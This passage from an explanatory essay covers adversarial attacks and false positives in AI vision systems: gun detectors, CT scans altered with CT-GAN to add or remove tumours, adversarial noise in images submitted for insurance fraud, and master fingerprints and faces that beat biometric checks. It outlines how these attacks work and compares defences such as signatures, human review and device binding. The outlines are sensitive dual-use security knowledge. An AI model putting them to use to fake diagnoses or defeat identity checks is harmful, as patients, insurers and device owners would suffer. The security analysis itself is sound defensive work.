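Someone who wanted to trigger one of these systems would probably not need an optimised pattern. In *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, Jacobs reports that a middle school locked down after ZeroEyes, a competing system, mistook a clarinet for a gun. ZeroEyes also has human analysts confirm each detection before it notifies a school or the police. The principal afterwards asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a gun. Jacobs doesn't say whether the student meant to cause an alarm.

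A toy gun would trigger a false alert more reliably than a clarinet, and the reviewers would have good reason to approve it. An image that only a network mistakes for a gun would be less useful to an attacker, since the reviewers would see a meaningless pattern and cancel the alert. A flood of such images could still do harm by tiring the reviewers or hiding a genuine alert among hundreds of false ones.

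A person who wants armed police to confront somebody can also make a false emergency call, a crime known as swatting. This is easier than fooling a camera, but the caller's voice and phone may leave evidence. A gun detector's report comes from the school's own system and includes a picture, so the police may be quicker to believe it. The attacker could also give the victim a misleading object to carry, without appearing on camera.

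### Tumours that are only in the scan

More people normally handle a medical scan than a gun alert, and the process is slower. A CT scanner combines X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture of the body, the hospital's network stores it, and a radiologist interprets it, sometimes with software. If the radiologist reports a possible tumour, another doctor usually orders further tests before anyone operates. This leaves time to find a mistake, but only someone with a reason to doubt the scan is likely to look for one.

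*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker could add lung cancer to a scan or remove it. The attack uses a generative adversarial network, an image generator trained to fool a second network. The program cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the middle, uses the generator to fill the gap with a tumour or healthy tissue, and puts the cube back. The alteration itself takes milliseconds, so malicious software could make it while the scan was on its way to the radiologist.

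The researchers gave altered and genuine scans to three radiologists without telling them about the tampering. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases with an inserted tumour and found no cancer in 94% of the cases with a tumour removed. A screening program based on a neural network misclassified all the altered scans.

Warning the radiologists helped less than one might expect. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) reports that after the warning they still accepted 60% of inserted tumours as real and had an error rate of 87% for removed ones. These percentages are rough because the sample was small.

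An inserted tumour differs from a fooling image because it fools both people and software by looking like cancer. A human check protects against errors that a person can see, such as a crisp packet that the software scores as a likely gun, but the radiologists had no visual evidence that the tumour was false.

The attacker needs access to the scan. Mirsky and colleagues tested this in a working hospital, with its permission, by secretly connecting a small device to the network between the scanner and the computers that store its images. The device let them intercept and change scans. The *CT-GAN* experiments cover both halves of the attack, which few experiments on cars do, although a hospital with better network security would be harder to enter.

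Software that looks for signs of tampering is one possible defence, and the 2021 comparison tested several methods. Even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 80,000 genuine scans if it checked the 80 million CT scans that the comparison reports for the United States. A digital signature is a better solution for this attack. The scanner signs the image when it creates it, and any later change makes the signature invalid, so the radiologist's computer can detect the change without judging whether a tumour looks real.

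### False diagnoses that somebody gets paid for

A signature does not help if the person who supplies the image wants it misread. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued that insurance fraud would give people this motive. American insurers pay doctors and hospitals for individual procedures, and some providers already exaggerate diagnoses in their billing codes to be paid more. If insurers use software to decide from an image whether a procedure was justified, a dishonest provider can alter the image instead.

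In one of the paper's examples, a little computed noise makes a network classify a harmless mole as malignant, though the mole looks the same to a person. A skin clinic could remove the mole, submit the altered photograph and collect the payment. The same group had earlier fooled networks for diagnosing eye disease, reading chest X-rays and classifying skin lesions, in some cases without access to the target network.

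This fraud is easier in some ways than an attack on a car. The provider sends an image file directly to the insurer, so the noise does not have to survive printing, weather or a change of angle. A clinic also submits many claims and learns which ones the insurer pays. But every altered image stays in the insurer's records, where an auditor can compare it with the patient's notes or show it to a dermatologist, who would see a harmless mole. Finlayson and colleagues argued from incentives and did not present a case of actual fraud.

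Their argument is in one respect more relevant now, because software does more than sort images into a few classes. In the 2026 tests, vision-language models described images that were missing, and they could do the same with a blank or failed scan. A hospital or insurer that relied on such a description would have a false diagnosis even though no one had tampered with the scan. The tests did not measure how often this happens in medical products, which may reject an empty image before the model receives it.

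### One fingerprint for many people

Identity checks usually act without a human reviewer. A phone compares a finger or face with stored data and, if they match, unlocks within about a second. Engineers call a false positive here a false match, and the false-match rate is the chance that a randomly chosen stranger passes as the owner. At a rate of 0.1%, one stranger in 1,000 would pass.

Nguyen and colleagues warned in 2014 that white noise might pass as a face. The best-known test of something similar used fingerprints. In *DeepMasterPrints* (2017), Bontrager, Roy and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on real fingerprints, so that any set of input numbers would produce a plausible new print. An evolutionary algorithm, like those that produced the fooling images, then searched for numbers whose print matched as many people as possible, with the generator keeping every candidate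 looking like a fingerprint.

The attack exploits the small sensors on phones, which capture only part of a fingerprint. Partial prints from different people resemble each other more than full prints do, and a phone stores several partial prints and unlocks if a finger matches any one of them. The table gives the results for prints from this kind of sensor.

| False-match rate of the system | People matched by one artificial print |
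|---|---|
| 1% | 76.7% |
| 0.1% | 22.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.1% |

At the middle setting, the artificial print matched more than 200 times as many people as the system's stated rate would suggest. This slightly overstates the print's advantage, because an ordinary stranger would also be checked against several stored prints. A strict threshold greatly reduces the risk. With the stated rate at 0.01%, a thief with 100 stolen phones could expect to open about one with a single print.

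Bontrager and colleagues compared image files and did not press anything against a sensor. A thief would have to make an artificial finger that reproduced the print accurately and passed any test for living skin. The attack also has to work within a few tries, since phones ask for a passcode after several failures.

*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Wolf and Friedlander, 2021) found that fewer than ten artificial "master faces" could match over 40% of the people in a standard collection of photographs. But when Terhörst and colleagues (2022) repeated the attack on six newer recognition networks and larger collections, a face designed on one network did about as well on another as an ordinary stranger's face. An attacker without the recognition network a bank uses would therefore gain little from a master face.

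These experiments only partly support the 2014 suggestion. An artificial input can match many people, especially on a small fingerprint sensor with a loose threshold. But the successful inputs look like fingerprints and faces, so the experiments don't show that noise would pass.

The stated false-match rate is a poor guide to security against these inputs, because it measures how often a stranger who isn't trying to pass is accepted. Apple gives a rate of 1 in 50,000 for one finger on Touch ID and less than 1 in a million for Face ID. Face ID also measures the depth of the face, so a flat photograph would fail that check.

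Current defences no longer depend on the biometric match alone. Under NIST's digital identity guidelines, revised in 2025, a fingerprint or face can be used only in combination with a physical device that belongs to the user, such as a phone, so a thief with a matching artificial fingerprint still needs the device. Remote checks, in which new bank customers film their own faces, are more exposed because the customer controls the camera. An attacker can feed a generated video straight into the bank's software without using a camera, so a test for reflections or screen edges may find nothing wrong. The software also has to verify that the images came from a real camera.

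### Reversing a false alarm

The table compares these uses with false braking in a car. The times are typical, except for the 19 minutes police took to arrive after the alarm at Kenwood.

| Use | Who acts, and how soon | Human check before action | Reversing the error | What an attacker gains from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | The car, within a second | None in a driverless car | The car can drive on, unless another vehicle has hit it | A stopped car |
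| Gun detector | Police, within minutes | Yes, but police may learn of the alert another way | Officers can release the person, but cannot undo a shot or the fear | Disruption, or harm to a chosen person |
| Medical scan | Doctors, over days or weeks | Yes, by a radiologist | A new scan can correct the diagnosis before treatment, but not after surgery | Payment for treatment, or harm to a patient |
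| Identity check | A phone or lock, within seconds | Usually none | The owner can block the account, but cannot recover copied data | Access to the phone, account or building |

Fraudsters and thieves have the strongest reason to cause a false positive, because a false diagnosis gets a procedure paid for and a false identity match unlocks a phone. A false gun alarm brings no money by itself, and someone who triggers one in front of a school's cameras is likely to be caught. Deliberate false gun alarms are therefore less attractive as a crime, but accidental ones remain dangerous.

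Human review would have prevented the handcuffing at Kenwood if everyone had waited for its result. It would also expose the altered mole, but not the inserted tumour, and a bank employee comparing two photographs might well accept an artificial face that resembles the customer. Making the software stricter is easier for identity checks than for cars. When a phone wrongly rejects its owner, the owner types a passcode and loses a few seconds. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian has no such fallback, so its designers cannot set nearly as strict a threshold.
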